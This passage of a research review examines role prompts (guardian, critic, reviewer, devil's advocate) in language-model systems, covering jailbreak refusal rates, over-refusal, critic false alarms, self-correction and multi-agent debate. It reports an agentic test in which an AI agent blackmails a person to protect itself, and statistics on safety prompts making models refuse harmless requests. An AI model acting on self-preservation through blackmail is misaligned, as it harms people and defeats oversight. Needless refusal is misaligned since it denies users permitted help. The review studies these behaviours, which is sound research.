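The way the roles were chosen could also have inflated the results. Zhou and colleagues tested single roles and then 30 pairs on SafeEdit, and kept the best pair. A pair chosen this way usually scores better on the test used to choose it than it would on a new one. That seems to matter little here, since the gains were large on WildJailbreak, which wasn't used in the search. On SafeEdit, role critics beat principle-based critics by only 1.5 points in three of the five models. The headline figure doesn't hold on every benchmark, though. With roles and critics, DeepSeek-V3 still gave unsafe answers to 16% of the Salad-Bench questions and 18% of the SafeEdit ones.

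### A test of blackmail

Zhou and colleagues also tried roles on a test from Anthropic in which an AI agent can blackmail a person to protect itself. They used GPT-4.1 and put the roles in its system prompt, without critics. In a scenario about an extramarital affair, the "principal" role reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 11%. In one about bribery, "principal" and "mother" together reduced it from 36% to 8%. The paper's introduction reports a fall from 65% to 8%, which combines the starting rate from the affair scenario with the final rate from the bribery scenario.

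These effects are large for a short prompt, and they concern what the agent does on its own initiative rather than which requests it refuses, so it is less likely that guardian roles only teach a model to refuse requests. However, the comparison agent had no role, and the role prompt again mentioned values and professional conduct, so a plain instruction to behave professionally might have worked as well. The best role also differed between the two scenarios, so a developer would not have known in advance which one to use.

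### "You are a safety monitor"

Hu and colleagues, who found that expert personas lowered accuracy on factual questions, ran a cleaner test of a role name on its own. One of their 12 personas was a safety monitor. The long version describes a specialist who looks for the intent behind a request, explains concerns and suggests safer alternatives. The shortest version is "You are a safety monitor."

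On the 79 jailbreaks in the JailbreakBench test, the paragraph-long version raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%, which is 14 more refusals. The five-word label raised it by 8.9 points, or seven refusals, about half as much. Seven refusals is a small number, but the label contained no instruction apart from the one its title implies.

The choice of persona also mattered more here than it did for accuracy. Averaged over three safety benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B refused 52.9% of harmful requests without a persona, 53.1% with the average persona and 62.0% with the matched one. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 60.3%, 59.4% and 67.3%. So a persona improved safety only when it was relevant. In the other study, "mother" and "scientist" had near-identical scores, but every prompt there told the model to uphold the role's standards, which may have turned every role into a kind of guardian.

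Mistral-7B, which already refused 85.5% of harmful requests, reached only 87.4%. The two reasoning-distilled models refused almost nothing with any persona. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the models' training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which contained no safety examples and seems to have erased the original models' tendency to refuse. If that is right, a role can strengthen a model's existing tendencies but can't create new ones.

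The test may exaggerate this result. It limited every response to 256 tokens, so a model that reasons at length may be cut off before it refuses. By default, each model also judged whether its own responses were refusals.

### Harmless requests refused by mistake

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on all these safety benchmarks, so a study also has to count how often the model refuses harmless requests. Researchers call this over-refusal, and it is equivalent to a critic's false alarms. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues measured it for their guardian roles. The long safety-monitor persona includes an instruction to avoid unnecessary refusals, but nobody checked whether the model followed it.

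The nearest evidence comes from safety prompts that don't assign a guardian role. In *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) wrote a long prompt that tells a model to answer dangerous messages with a supportive refusal and a referral to professional help. They tested it on XSTest, which has 250 harmless requests that look dangerous and 200 similar ones that are dangerous. With the prompt, Qwen3.5-27B refused 78.5% of the harmful requests, up from 59.0%. It also refused 24.0% of the harmless ones, up from 13.2%, although the prompt said to answer educational and research questions normally.

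Whether this is a good trade depends on how many of the requests are harmful. If a system received 1,000 requests like those in XSTest and 100 of them were harmful, then at these rates the prompt would make it refuse about 20 more harmful requests and about 97 more harmless ones.

Most requests don't look dangerous, so needless refusals should be less common in ordinary use. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested Self-Reminder, which adds a safety reminder to the prompt. The model refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding tasks, but its refusal rate on XSTest requests that look dangerous but are harmless rose by 8.34 percentage points. A developer who checked only the ordinary tasks would conclude that the reminder caused almost no needless refusals.

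Methods that review each request can be much stricter. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 defences on six open-weight models. The most effective was Self-Defend, which has a model consider the intent of a request before answering. With it, Gemma-2-9B accepted no harmful requests, down from 11%, but fully refused more than half of the harmless XSTest requests. Safety prompts had uneven effects. Self-Reminder reduced the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B accepted from 7.5% to 3.0%, but raised DeepSeek-V2-Lite's share from 18.1% to 21.0%.

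### Stricter or more discerning

A rise in both kinds of refusal could mean that a model has become stricter, or that it has also become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two using signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z turns each share into a position on a normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

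- discriminability d′ = z(H) − z(F), which is higher when the model separates the two kinds of request better
- criterion c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is lower when the model refuses more readily

Unlike Youden's index, d′ stays the same when a model merely becomes stricter, provided the normal-curve assumption holds. By these formulas, d′ rose slightly in the results from Barmina and colleagues, from 1.34 to 1.50, while c fell more, from 0.44 to −0.04. So the prompt may have made the model slightly better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but it mainly made the model more inclined to refuse.

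Gupta and Tanwisuth found a similar pattern across 13 models and 72 system prompts. All 13 models refused more readily with prompts that put refusal first, such as "Be safety-first when responding", than with prompts that put answering first. The criterion averaged 0.302 with refusal-first prompts and 0.553 with answer-first ones. For a model with typical discriminability (d′), this means refusing about 81% of harmful requests instead of 74%, and 7% of harmless ones instead of 4%. More explicit instructions also lowered the criterion but had no reliable effect on d′.

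Discriminability depended much more on the model than on the prompt. Two larger R1-distilled models scored lowest, at about 1, but even they refused harmful requests more often than harmless ones. This is another reason to doubt that distillation always leaves a model with no safety behaviour for a role to strengthen.

The 13 models include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these three received only 28 to 30 requests each. The prompts were also instructions, not role labels. "You are a safety monitor" probably works much like a brief instruction to be careful, but a direct test would need to use the label with both harmful and harmless requests.

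Two studies of other personas suggest that a role's effects may be less predictable. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with personas were at first more likely to comply with harmful requests and more likely to refuse harmless ones. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 models personas based on gender, race, religion or disability. Some personas increased false refusals in some models, but the effect was smaller in more capable models. Neither study tested guardian roles, whose titles give a model a much more direct reason to refuse.

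### Refusing a request and finding a mistake

Refusal is an unusually easy behaviour for a role to improve. Training has already given most models many examples of harmful requests and how to decline them, so a guardian role only has to make the model use that training more often. But finding a mistake in a proof or a program usually requires the model to work out the correct version, and a title that makes it more cautious doesn't give it the knowledge to do that.

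The critic loop also has an advantage with harmful requests that it would lack in most other work. When a critic rejects an unsafe answer, the generator can fix the problem by declining to answer, which usually counts as a success. It couldn't fix a faulty program that way, because it would still have to write a correct one. Response times on SafeEdit are consistent with the generator declining harmful requests. Qwen3-8B averaged 3.7 seconds per response without a role and 2.0 seconds with one, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to safe responses being shorter.

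## Critic roles: errors caught and false alarms raised

Guardian roles mainly make models refuse more readily, and the word "critic" could also make an instance reject more work without making it better at telling faulty work from correct work. A clean test would give two instances the same instructions and the same mix of faulty and correct answers, call one a critic and the other something neutral, and count the faulty answers each accepts and the correct answers each rejects. The closest experiments either add instructions along with the name or keep the role fixed and change the model.

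### Strict and lenient judges

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small open-weight models, with at most 14 billion parameters, as judges that marked other models' answers correct or incorrect. The questions came from eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. Five of the judges also worked under six personas: Strict, Lenient, Industry, Logic, Safety and Helpfulness. Each percentage below is the share of 64,824 verdicts that agreed with an answer-checking program.

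| Judge | Form of verdict | No persona | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | one word | 89.5% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Phi-4 | one word | 89.6% | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | one word | 87.6% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | one word | 88.2% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | after reasoning | 87.6% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | one word | 86.8% | 86.7% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | after reasoning | 83.7% | 78.3% | 81.3% |

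The personas hardly affected the two best judges. Qwen3-4B became more accurate with both the strict and the lenient persona, which a change in strictness alone is unlikely to explain. All six personas raised its accuracy on one-word answers, so the benefit probably came from having extra text in the prompt rather than from the text's content.

The large losses, both of more than ten percentage points in accuracy, are easier to explain. In each case, the persona changed how readily the judge rejected answers. The lenient persona told the judge to give partial credit, and Llama-3.1-8B then accepted wrong answers that had plausible reasoning. The strict persona led Phi-4-mini to reject correct answers, but only when it reasoned before giving a verdict. Laddha and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives the persona more chances to influence the result.

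These judges had an unusually easy job because they saw the reference answer and could often compare it with the one they were marking. A critic in a working system usually has no reference answer, so a persona may influence its verdict more. Stricter judging could still have helped here, since about 60–65% of the mistakes the three best judges made in their one-word verdicts were wrong answers they had accepted. But the strict persona improved Phi-4 by only a quarter of a point.

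*Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2026) added one sentence before a standard judging prompt, "You are acting as" followed by a persona. Six models then rated how relevant documents were to search queries, as human assessors had also done. One persona, the evidence verifier, is close to a critic because it values factual correctness and reliable sources and penalises unsupported claims.

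The study measured agreement with human ratings by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The evidence verifier persona lowered GPT-4o's kappa by 0.080 on one set of queries and 0.116 on the other. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 0.102 and 0.047. For the other four models, the change was between −0.014 and +0.023. Every persona in the study, including the professional search-quality rater, lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the human ratings.

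Some personas deliberately had little to do with the query, such as a designer of nightclub interiors for a question about school testing. On the set of shorter queries, this kind of persona raised Qwen2.5-72B's agreement with people more than any other kind did (+0.039). It lowered the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's agreement by 0.193. Irrelevant expertise probably didn't improve the larger model's judgment, so the gain may come from a change in how generously it rated documents.

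Mohtadi and colleagues also used the ratings to score whole search engines on a scale from 0 to 1. On the longer queries, the evidence verifier changed these scores by 0.016 on average, and the irrelevant personas based on lists of job skills changed them by 0.052. With several personas, GPT-4o scored the search engines lower than people did, but the stronger models usually ranked the engines in nearly the same order as people did. This is roughly what we would expect if a persona makes an assessor stricter or more lenient without much changing its ability to tell results apart.

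### Asking a code reviewer for more

Developers often ask a critic not only for a verdict but also to explain its objections and propose repairs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that these added tasks made models reject too many correct programs, while the rate at which they accepted faulty ones stayed comparatively low. Asking for a fix may have this effect because it implies that the program is faulty.

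*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) repeated the comparison with recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Qwen 3.8 Flash. The fuller prompt raised the false-alarm rate by 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 6.7), with increases ranging from 2.6 points for GPT-6 Luna to 8.3 for Qwen 3.8 Flash. The reviewers already missed very few faults, so the false-accept rate had little room to fall and went from 1.0% to 0.8%. Together, these changes lowered Youden's index by about 0.05.

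However, many of the rejected programs that had been labeled correct had real defects that the benchmark's tests missed. On a set of programs with corrected labels, the false-alarm rate was 3.7% with the short prompt and 5.9% with the full one, a gap of 2.2 points. So some of the full prompt's apparent extra false alarms were correct rejections. The same problem affects any study of critics that relies on imperfect tests to decide which work is faulty, and it will get worse as critics become better than the tests at finding defects.

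The effect of a role's wording has been harder to separate from the effect of the task. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) compared six versions of a critic in systems for cleaning data. On one error-detection benchmark, all the tested versions raised F1 by 12.3 to 27.2 points over a single instance. A constructive critic raised it the most, so critics evidently did not need to be hostile to help. But F1 can rise simply because a critic flags more, and the systems with critics also had extra rounds of discussion.

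The same constructive critic was among the worst when the job was to produce data rather than check it. One cause was its rule of thumb of checking whether a value appears in the original table. This works well for spotting errors, but when the executor has to fill in a missing value, the right answer is by definition not in the table. The critic then rejects correct work for a plausible reason. A developer who tested the critic only on error detection would miss this.

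### One reviewer role, three models

If the role did most of the work, different models should perform similarly in it. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tested this by giving one reviewer role to three models. The task was a set of 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers, and the procedure was short:

1. The executor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solves the problem.
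2. The reviewer reads the problem and the solution, but not the reference answer. It writes a critique and either accepts or rejects the solution.
3. After a rejection, the executor receives its solution and the critique, and revises once. The revision becomes the final answer.

The executor solved each of the 100 problems once, and all the reviewers saw the same solutions, of which 52 were correct. One reviewer was another instance of the executor's model. The others were gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized open-weight model from OpenAI, and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of these problems itself.

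| | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 41 of 48 | 27 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Correct answers rejected | 18 of 52 | 1 of 52 | 0 of 52 |
| Detection rate | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Youden's index | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Final accuracy (52% without review) | 58% | 64% | 52% |

Self-review caught far more errors than gpt-oss-20b did, but it also raised many more false alarms, so by Youden's index the two discriminated almost equally well. By d′, gpt-oss-20b did better, with about 2.2 against 1.5, but that comparison is fragile because gpt-oss-20b's score depends heavily on its single false alarm.

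The two reviewers can also differ in usefulness despite their equal scores on Youden's index. If only 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, self-review at the same rates would catch about 85 errors and reject about 312 correct answers. The other reviewer would catch about 56 errors and reject about 17 correct answers. Self-review would then be the better choice only if missing an error did roughly ten times as much harm as a false alarm.

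The role was the same in all three cases, yet the detection rate ranged from 4% to 85%. Llama-3.1-8B wrote fluent reviews that mostly restated the executor's reasoning and approved it. One review endorsed an answer of 6, with a description of the geometry, when the reference answer was 133. The reviewer role made the model write like a reviewer but didn't give it the mathematical ability the task needed. Its reviews doubled the number of tokens used without changing any of the 100 final answers.

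The reason gpt-oss-20b did well is less clear. It comes from a different family, so it may make different mistakes from the executor, but it also differs in ability and apparently wrote much more. Each problem took an average of 668 tokens with no review, 2,207 with self-review and 3,511 with review by gpt-oss-20b, even though gpt-oss-20b triggered fewer than half as many revisions as self-review. The experiment did not test an executor that used the extra tokens to attempt each problem several times and return its most common answer.

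In an early run, the provider's limit on how much text it would process cut off many of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, so Tanveer showed every reviewer only the last 2,000 characters of the solution. A reviewer could reject a correct solution because an earlier step was missing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) similarly proposes that AI overseers become more inclined to reject work when they can't connect its claims to evidence. If that happened here, self-review's 35% false-alarm rate would be lower with complete solutions.

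Even after the change, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable, and the system counted them as acceptances. Tanveer points out that the model's detection rate is therefore a lower bound. Its false-alarm rate is too, since a completed review might have rejected a correct answer. But if all 16 unreadable reviews concerned correct answers and half would have been rejections, the false-alarm rate would be 9 in 52, or 17%, which is still half that of self-review.

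### What happened after each rejection

Uptake matters as well as detection, so Tanveer followed every rejection to its outcome.

| Outcome of the rejection | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong answer replaced by another wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong answer left unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Correct answer spoiled | 3 | 0 | 0 |
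| Correct answer left unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| All rejections | 59 | 28 | 2 |

Self-review found 14 more wrong answers than review by gpt-oss-20b but led to three fewer repairs. It also made three correct answers wrong, for a net gain of six. That gain could easily be due to chance (p = 0.146), whereas the gain of 12 with gpt-oss-20b is unlikely to be (p = 0.0005). The comparison of final accuracy between the two reviewers is inconclusive (p = 0.238).

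For self-review, the share of repaired answers (r) was 9/41, or 22%, and the share of spoiled answers (s) was 3/18, or 17%. For gpt-oss-20b, r was 12/27, or 44%. After most of self-review's correct rejections, the executor made a different mistake, and after another nine it changed nothing.

Self-review did little damage mainly because the executor ignored 15 of its 18 false alarms. In the other three cases, it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. One critique cited a real theorem about circles to argue that the correct answer, 17, was too high, and the executor changed it to 7. If the executor had changed its answer after all 18 false alarms, accuracy would have been 43%, below the 52% it achieved with no reviewer.

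Tanveer concludes that developers should care more about how often a reviewer's rejections are justified than about how many errors it finds. Of gpt-oss-20b's 28 rejections, 27 were justified, compared with 41 of 59 in self-review. The advice fits these two reviewers, but it is incomplete, because Llama-3.1-8B made only two rejections, and although both were justified, they brought no improvement.

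### Correct criticism that changes nothing

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, found the same limitation on a larger scale. They tested two systems on 4,181 olympiad problems, with gpt-oss-120b in every role. One was a pipeline in which a planner broke down the problem, an executor answered it and a reviewer approved the answer or sent it back. In the other, three peers discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it. Both could try again after an external checker marked an answer wrong.

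| | Pipeline with reviewer | Discussion among peers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Share of useful criticisms after which the answer changed | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Share of useful criticisms that led to a repair | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Share of false alarms that left a correct answer alone | 92% | 71% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The specialised reviewer was right more often when it objected, yet its system solved fewer problems. In the pipeline, the executor could acknowledge the reviewer's comments and then ignore them. In the discussion, criticism became part of the shared answer, which nobody could submit until everyone agreed. For the same reason, false alarms did more damage in the discussion.

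The rules partly explain the gap in uptake. Yang and colleagues measured whether the answer the system carried forward had changed, and a system that requires unanimous approval will change its answer more often, however persuasive the criticism is. A single instance that could retry after a failure solved 78.8% of the problems, using 48,000 tokens per problem. The extra instances improved on that result, but the discussion used about 616,000 tokens per problem and the pipeline used 400,000.

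They also tried to increase uptake within the pipeline. When the executor had to acknowledge each criticism explicitly, uptake fell from 33.6% to 17.5% and accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The executor could apparently meet the requirement by writing an acknowledgment and keeping its answer. Putting the reviewer's comments directly into the text the executor worked from raised accuracy to 86.3%, but uptake was 22.7%, still lower than in the original pipeline, so measured uptake can't be the only reason accuracy improved.

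A smaller test with Gemma 3 27B showed the same contrast. The specialised reviewer's warnings were more accurate than those in the discussion (88.1% against 72.2%), but the answer changed after only 9.2% of its useful criticisms, against 74.2% in the discussion. The systems ranked differently overall with this model, which is another reason not to treat how often criticism changes the answer as a substitute for accuracy.

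### Self-correction from 2023 to 2026

Tanveer summarises earlier research on the kind of self-review used in these experiments. Madaan and colleagues (2023) reported in *Self-Refine* that models could improve their work by criticising and rewriting it. Huang and colleagues (2024) then found that a model asked to review its reasoning without outside help did not improve it and often made it worse. Tyen and colleagues (2024) attributed this failure to models' trouble finding logical mistakes, which they could correct reliably when told where the mistakes were.

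Part of the disappointing result has also appeared in somewhat newer models. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to review its answers to graduate-level science questions, and its accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.5%. They also studied debate, and used five models and four sets of questions in all. Across 14 combinations of model, method and questions, between 53% and 94% of changed answers ended up wrong.

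This study defines "detection" loosely, counting any changed answer, even if the model noticed no error and only calculated differently the second time. Changing one wrong answer to another wastes effort but doesn't lower accuracy, so a review can help even when most changed answers are wrong, as long as it corrects more answers than it spoils. In debate on competition mathematics, 84% of GPT-4.1's changed answers were wrong, but the system's accuracy rose by 8.5 points. Much of that gain probably came from choosing the majority answer among three instances.

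Nilayam and colleagues also report that fewer than 2% of changes started from a correct answer. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-4.1's results on the science questions. The model changed its answer 126 times over three runs, and about 43 of these changes produced a correct answer. Yet accuracy fell by two points, which would require roughly 55 correct answers to have become wrong, rather than the two or three that a 2% rate implies. Unreadable answers might explain some of the difference, but they made up less than 6% of the total. Damage to correct work may therefore be more common than reported.

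Tanveer's results are compatible with the explanation from Tyen and colleagues, even though self-review detected 85% of wrong answers and still produced few repairs. Rejecting a wrong answer is easier than finding the mistake in it. A reviewer that rejects 59 answers out of 100 will be right about many of them even if its stated reasons are wrong, and Tanveer found that some of the critiques described flaws that didn't exist. The executor would then have been told that its answer was wrong, but not where the mistake was.

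*CriticGEC* (2026) tested how much the content of a critique matters when a Qwen3 model, the executor, corrects Chinese grammar. An ordinary Qwen3-8B critic made the executor's corrections worse. A critic trained for the task raised the score from 19.03 to 46.44 on a scale that weights precision above the number of errors found. The researchers then cut the trained critic's comments to "Incorrect; please try again" or a statement that the answer was correct. The executor found slightly more errors but made many more unnecessary changes, because a bare rejection prompted it to change something without showing what to change.

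Newer training methods reward a critic for its effect on the answer. *ReCrit* (2026) classifies each review by whether it repairs a wrong answer, spoils a correct one, keeps a correct one or leaves a wrong one wrong, and trains the model on these outcomes. In one version, reviews repaired 8.11% of answers to scientific questions and spoiled 1.68%, which raised accuracy from 46.57% to 53.00%. Rewarding only the correctness of the final solution had little effect. These gains came from training, so a role label alone probably would not produce them.

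The benefit also depends on the quality of the work the critic reviews. In *HeurekaBench* (2026), a critic reviewed the conclusions of an AI agent that analyses biological data. When Qwen3-235B ran the agent, the critic improved weak answers but made stronger ones worse. Answers to only seven questions improved meaningfully, compared with 16 when GPT-OSS-120B ran the agent. Placing the critic earlier, after the agent had drafted its plan, could disrupt the later analysis.

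The early conclusion that models can't correct their own reasoning was therefore too general, although it still holds for some models that are only told to check their work. A model reviewing its own work without training as a critic can be harsh as well as lenient. Other researchers have found that models favour their own text, but Tanveer's self-reviewer rejected more than a third of its own correct answers.

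### A flaw that did not exist

Using more critics doesn't always prevent false alarms, even if a false alarm has to fool all of them to get through. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a 31-day effort that used teams of model instances to look for defects in security software, compilers and the C++ programming language standard. In an early campaign with more than 80 instances, the instances reported a serious vulnerability in a widely used cryptography library, but the vulnerability did not exist.

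The paper gives two counts of the instances that wrongly confirmed a software flaw. The introduction puts the number at more than 80, including reviewers with an explicit adversarial role. In the detailed account, ten dedicated reviewers confirmed the flaw unanimously, including one that ran on a more capable model and had the final say. In both versions, an instance with a fresh context then compiled the software and ran a test with three cases, which showed that the flaw did not exist.

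Instances of the same model are not independent reviewers, because they share training. Ten independent reviewers, each with a 50% chance of believing a false report, would all believe it about once in 1,000 cases. Here, the instances all relied on the same mistaken assumption about how the software behaved, and telling some of them to be adversarial did not give them any new facts. Agarwal afterwards required an actual test before any vulnerability was reported, so agreement among reviewers was no longer enough.

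The later version of the method kept adversarial roles but added other differences between the reviewers. Some saw only the claim, so they could not adopt the original argument. A model from another family then reviewed the candidates that passed. In one campaign, that model found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that instances of the first family had approved. Across all campaigns, it eliminated only about five of the roughly 135 rejected candidates, but all five had passed every earlier review.

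Overall, the process rejected about 79% of 171 candidate defects. Nobody knows how many of the rejected candidates were real, so this is not a detection rate. At least one was real, a flaw in an image-colour library that the reviewers unanimously dismissed because they saw no practical way to trigger it. The human operator kept the case open, and an instance given the opposite assignment, to look for a way to make the flaw matter, found one. The flaw later received an official vulnerability number.

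The second role may not explain that discovery, because the instance also received a new task and searched a part of the problem that the others had not. Agarwal was the only operator, changed the method as the work went on, and never removed one component at a time to see what it contributed. The false vulnerability is more informative than the success rate because it shows, without a control group, that many reviewers can be wrong together. A critic that can run a test can get evidence that changing its role name would not provide.

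## Agents told to disagree: debate and the devil's advocate

A critic reviews finished work. In multi-agent debate, by contrast, several instances answer the same question and then argue about it. Yilun Du and colleagues published an influential version in 2023, which several later experiments reuse:

1. Each instance answers the question alone and explains its reasoning.
2. Each instance reads the others' answers and reasoning, along with its own, and writes an updated answer.
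3. Step 2 repeats for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

Other versions tell one instance to object. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes the prompts for such a system. One instance defends an answer, a second receives that defence with the words "You disagree with my answer", and a moderator decides between them. The second instance is a devil's advocate because it has to object even if it hasn't found a mistake.

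Designers tell one instance to disagree because instances of the same model often make the same mistakes and may accept each other's answers too quickly. The opponent at least makes the group consider a second answer. But an objection from an instance that always objects isn't evidence of a mistake, so any benefit has to come from its arguments and from a person or model that can judge them.

Extra attempts and voting can raise accuracy without debate, so a fair test compares the debate's final answer with a vote on the initial answers, or with a vote taken after each instance has revised its answer alone.

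### Hostile replies and unchanged opinions

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) tested whether combative instructions change what models conclude or only what they write. Qian gave committees of two or three members 50 questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Each committee consisted of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, different GPT-5.6 models, or a mix of GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines.

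Each member first chose an answer and wrote a paragraph defending it. The members then took turns replying to each other, with a new instruction for each turn. The friendly instruction was to look for common ground and concede readily. The hostile one was to stress-test every position, with the warning that "premature consensus is a failure". The neutral condition added no instruction about tone. With each reply, the member also privately recorded how much it agreed with the message it was answering and its current view on the survey question.

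| Two-member committees | Strong agreement, friendly | Strong agreement, hostile | Qualified disagreement, hostile | Turns in which a member changed its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 92.3% | 16.7% | 12.0% | 4.1% |
| Same family | 81.0% | 19.3% | 23.0% | 5.2% |
| Mixed families | 70.7% | 9.7% | 43.7% | 4.8% |

Across all committee types and sizes, members reported strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5–19.3% of hostile ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the text of a sample of replies without seeing the members' own labels or instructions, and its ratings matched the members' in 82–92% of cases. Yet Qian found that 92.2–96.6% of members' last choices were the same as their first. Mixing model families produced more open disagreement, but members changed their choices hardly more often.

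Qian also measured how likely the two open-weight models were to choose each option. Qwen3.8-27B gave the option it eventually chose a probability of 45.9% when it saw only the question and 93.0% once the conversation contained its own answer. Objections from another member then had little effect on the probability, but in 46 of 55 cases they lowered Qwen's most likely rating of its earlier paragraph of reasons from "completely agree" to "mostly agree". Inkling's rating rarely changed.

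The hostile instruction still allowed a member to agree if convinced, so Qian ran a stricter test with a true devil's advocate. In 300 cases, one member of a mixed pair had private instructions to oppose the other's conclusion. The share of recipients who replied with qualified disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%. But recipients changed their answer in only 7.7% of cases, against 6.4% when the same debates continued without the instruction, a difference of about four cases.

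These questions have no right answer, so the study measures changes of opinion, not accuracy. A member may keep its opinion because it resists good arguments or because it received none. Many members also had little to argue about, since 65–92% of replies with no tone instruction expressed strong agreement. The prompt told members not to change their position merely because they had to report it, which may have made them less likely to change.

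### Peacemakers and troublemakers

When questions have right answers, researchers can check whether a combative member improves the result. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) wrote eight personas, ranging from a troublemaker that reasons independently and is willing to disagree to a peacemaker that seeks harmony even at the expense of accuracy. They tested every combination of personas in pairs of Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B instances that debated for five rounds.

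On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a single Qwen instance scored 85.5%. Two Qwen instances without personas scored 83.6% after debating. Pairs with personas scored between 82.0% and 83.9%, and two peacemakers scored lowest. The best combination answered only three more of the 1,221 questions correctly than the pair without personas, and did worse than one instance alone. Yao and colleagues tried 45 combinations, so the best one could easily be three questions ahead by chance.

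Personas mattered somewhat more when a Qwen instance debated a Llama instance. Accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.1% with personas and was 81.0% without them. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers and troublemakers, but Qwen and Llama did best when both were troublemakers. The clearest result is that two very agreeable debaters do badly, which is unsurprising because their prompts told them to put agreement before accuracy.

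Other changes to the system had larger effects. Three Qwen instances without personas scored 72.1% on MMLU-Pro, against 66.5% for one, though a vote among three independent answers might account for much of that gain. Adding a judge raised the Qwen pair's score on CommonsenseQA from 83.6% to 86.7%, and the judge's persona, agreeable or independent, made little difference.

### Correct answers abandoned

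In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. They compared a majority vote on the initial answers with a vote after two rounds of debate, using 100 questions from each test and repeating the experiment five times. The table shows accuracy before and after debate for five of the ten teams.

| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
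|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT, one Llama | 74.8% → 74.0% | 82.6% → 81.0% | 93.6% → 94.6% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |

Debate lowered the score in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. Many of the differences are small enough to be chance, but some of the losses are not. Instances changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Although no instance had a title or any authority over the others, an instance was most likely to give up a correct answer when no other instance agreed with it.

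Wynn and colleagues then tried to make the instances favour accuracy over agreement. The new prompt set a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one and told the model to maximise its total, but it gave the instances no new way to work out which answer was correct. They gave up correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often.

Following a majority can be a sensible way to maximise that payoff. Suppose three instances answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. If two disagree with the third, the odds that the two are right are

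p²(1 − p) : p(1 − p)² = p : (1 − p)

With p = 0.7, the lone instance should switch, although it will give up a correct answer 30% of the time. The argument fails when the majority's errors are not independent, as is likely with copies of one model, or when the other instances are weaker. An instance that can't detect these cases will sometimes follow the majority when it shouldn't.

For the same reason, making a model less likely to change its answer may not help. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that methods that help models resist wrong peers also make them less receptive to correct ones. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an intervention that ignored which answer was correct. It reduced both harmful and helpful changes of answer, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

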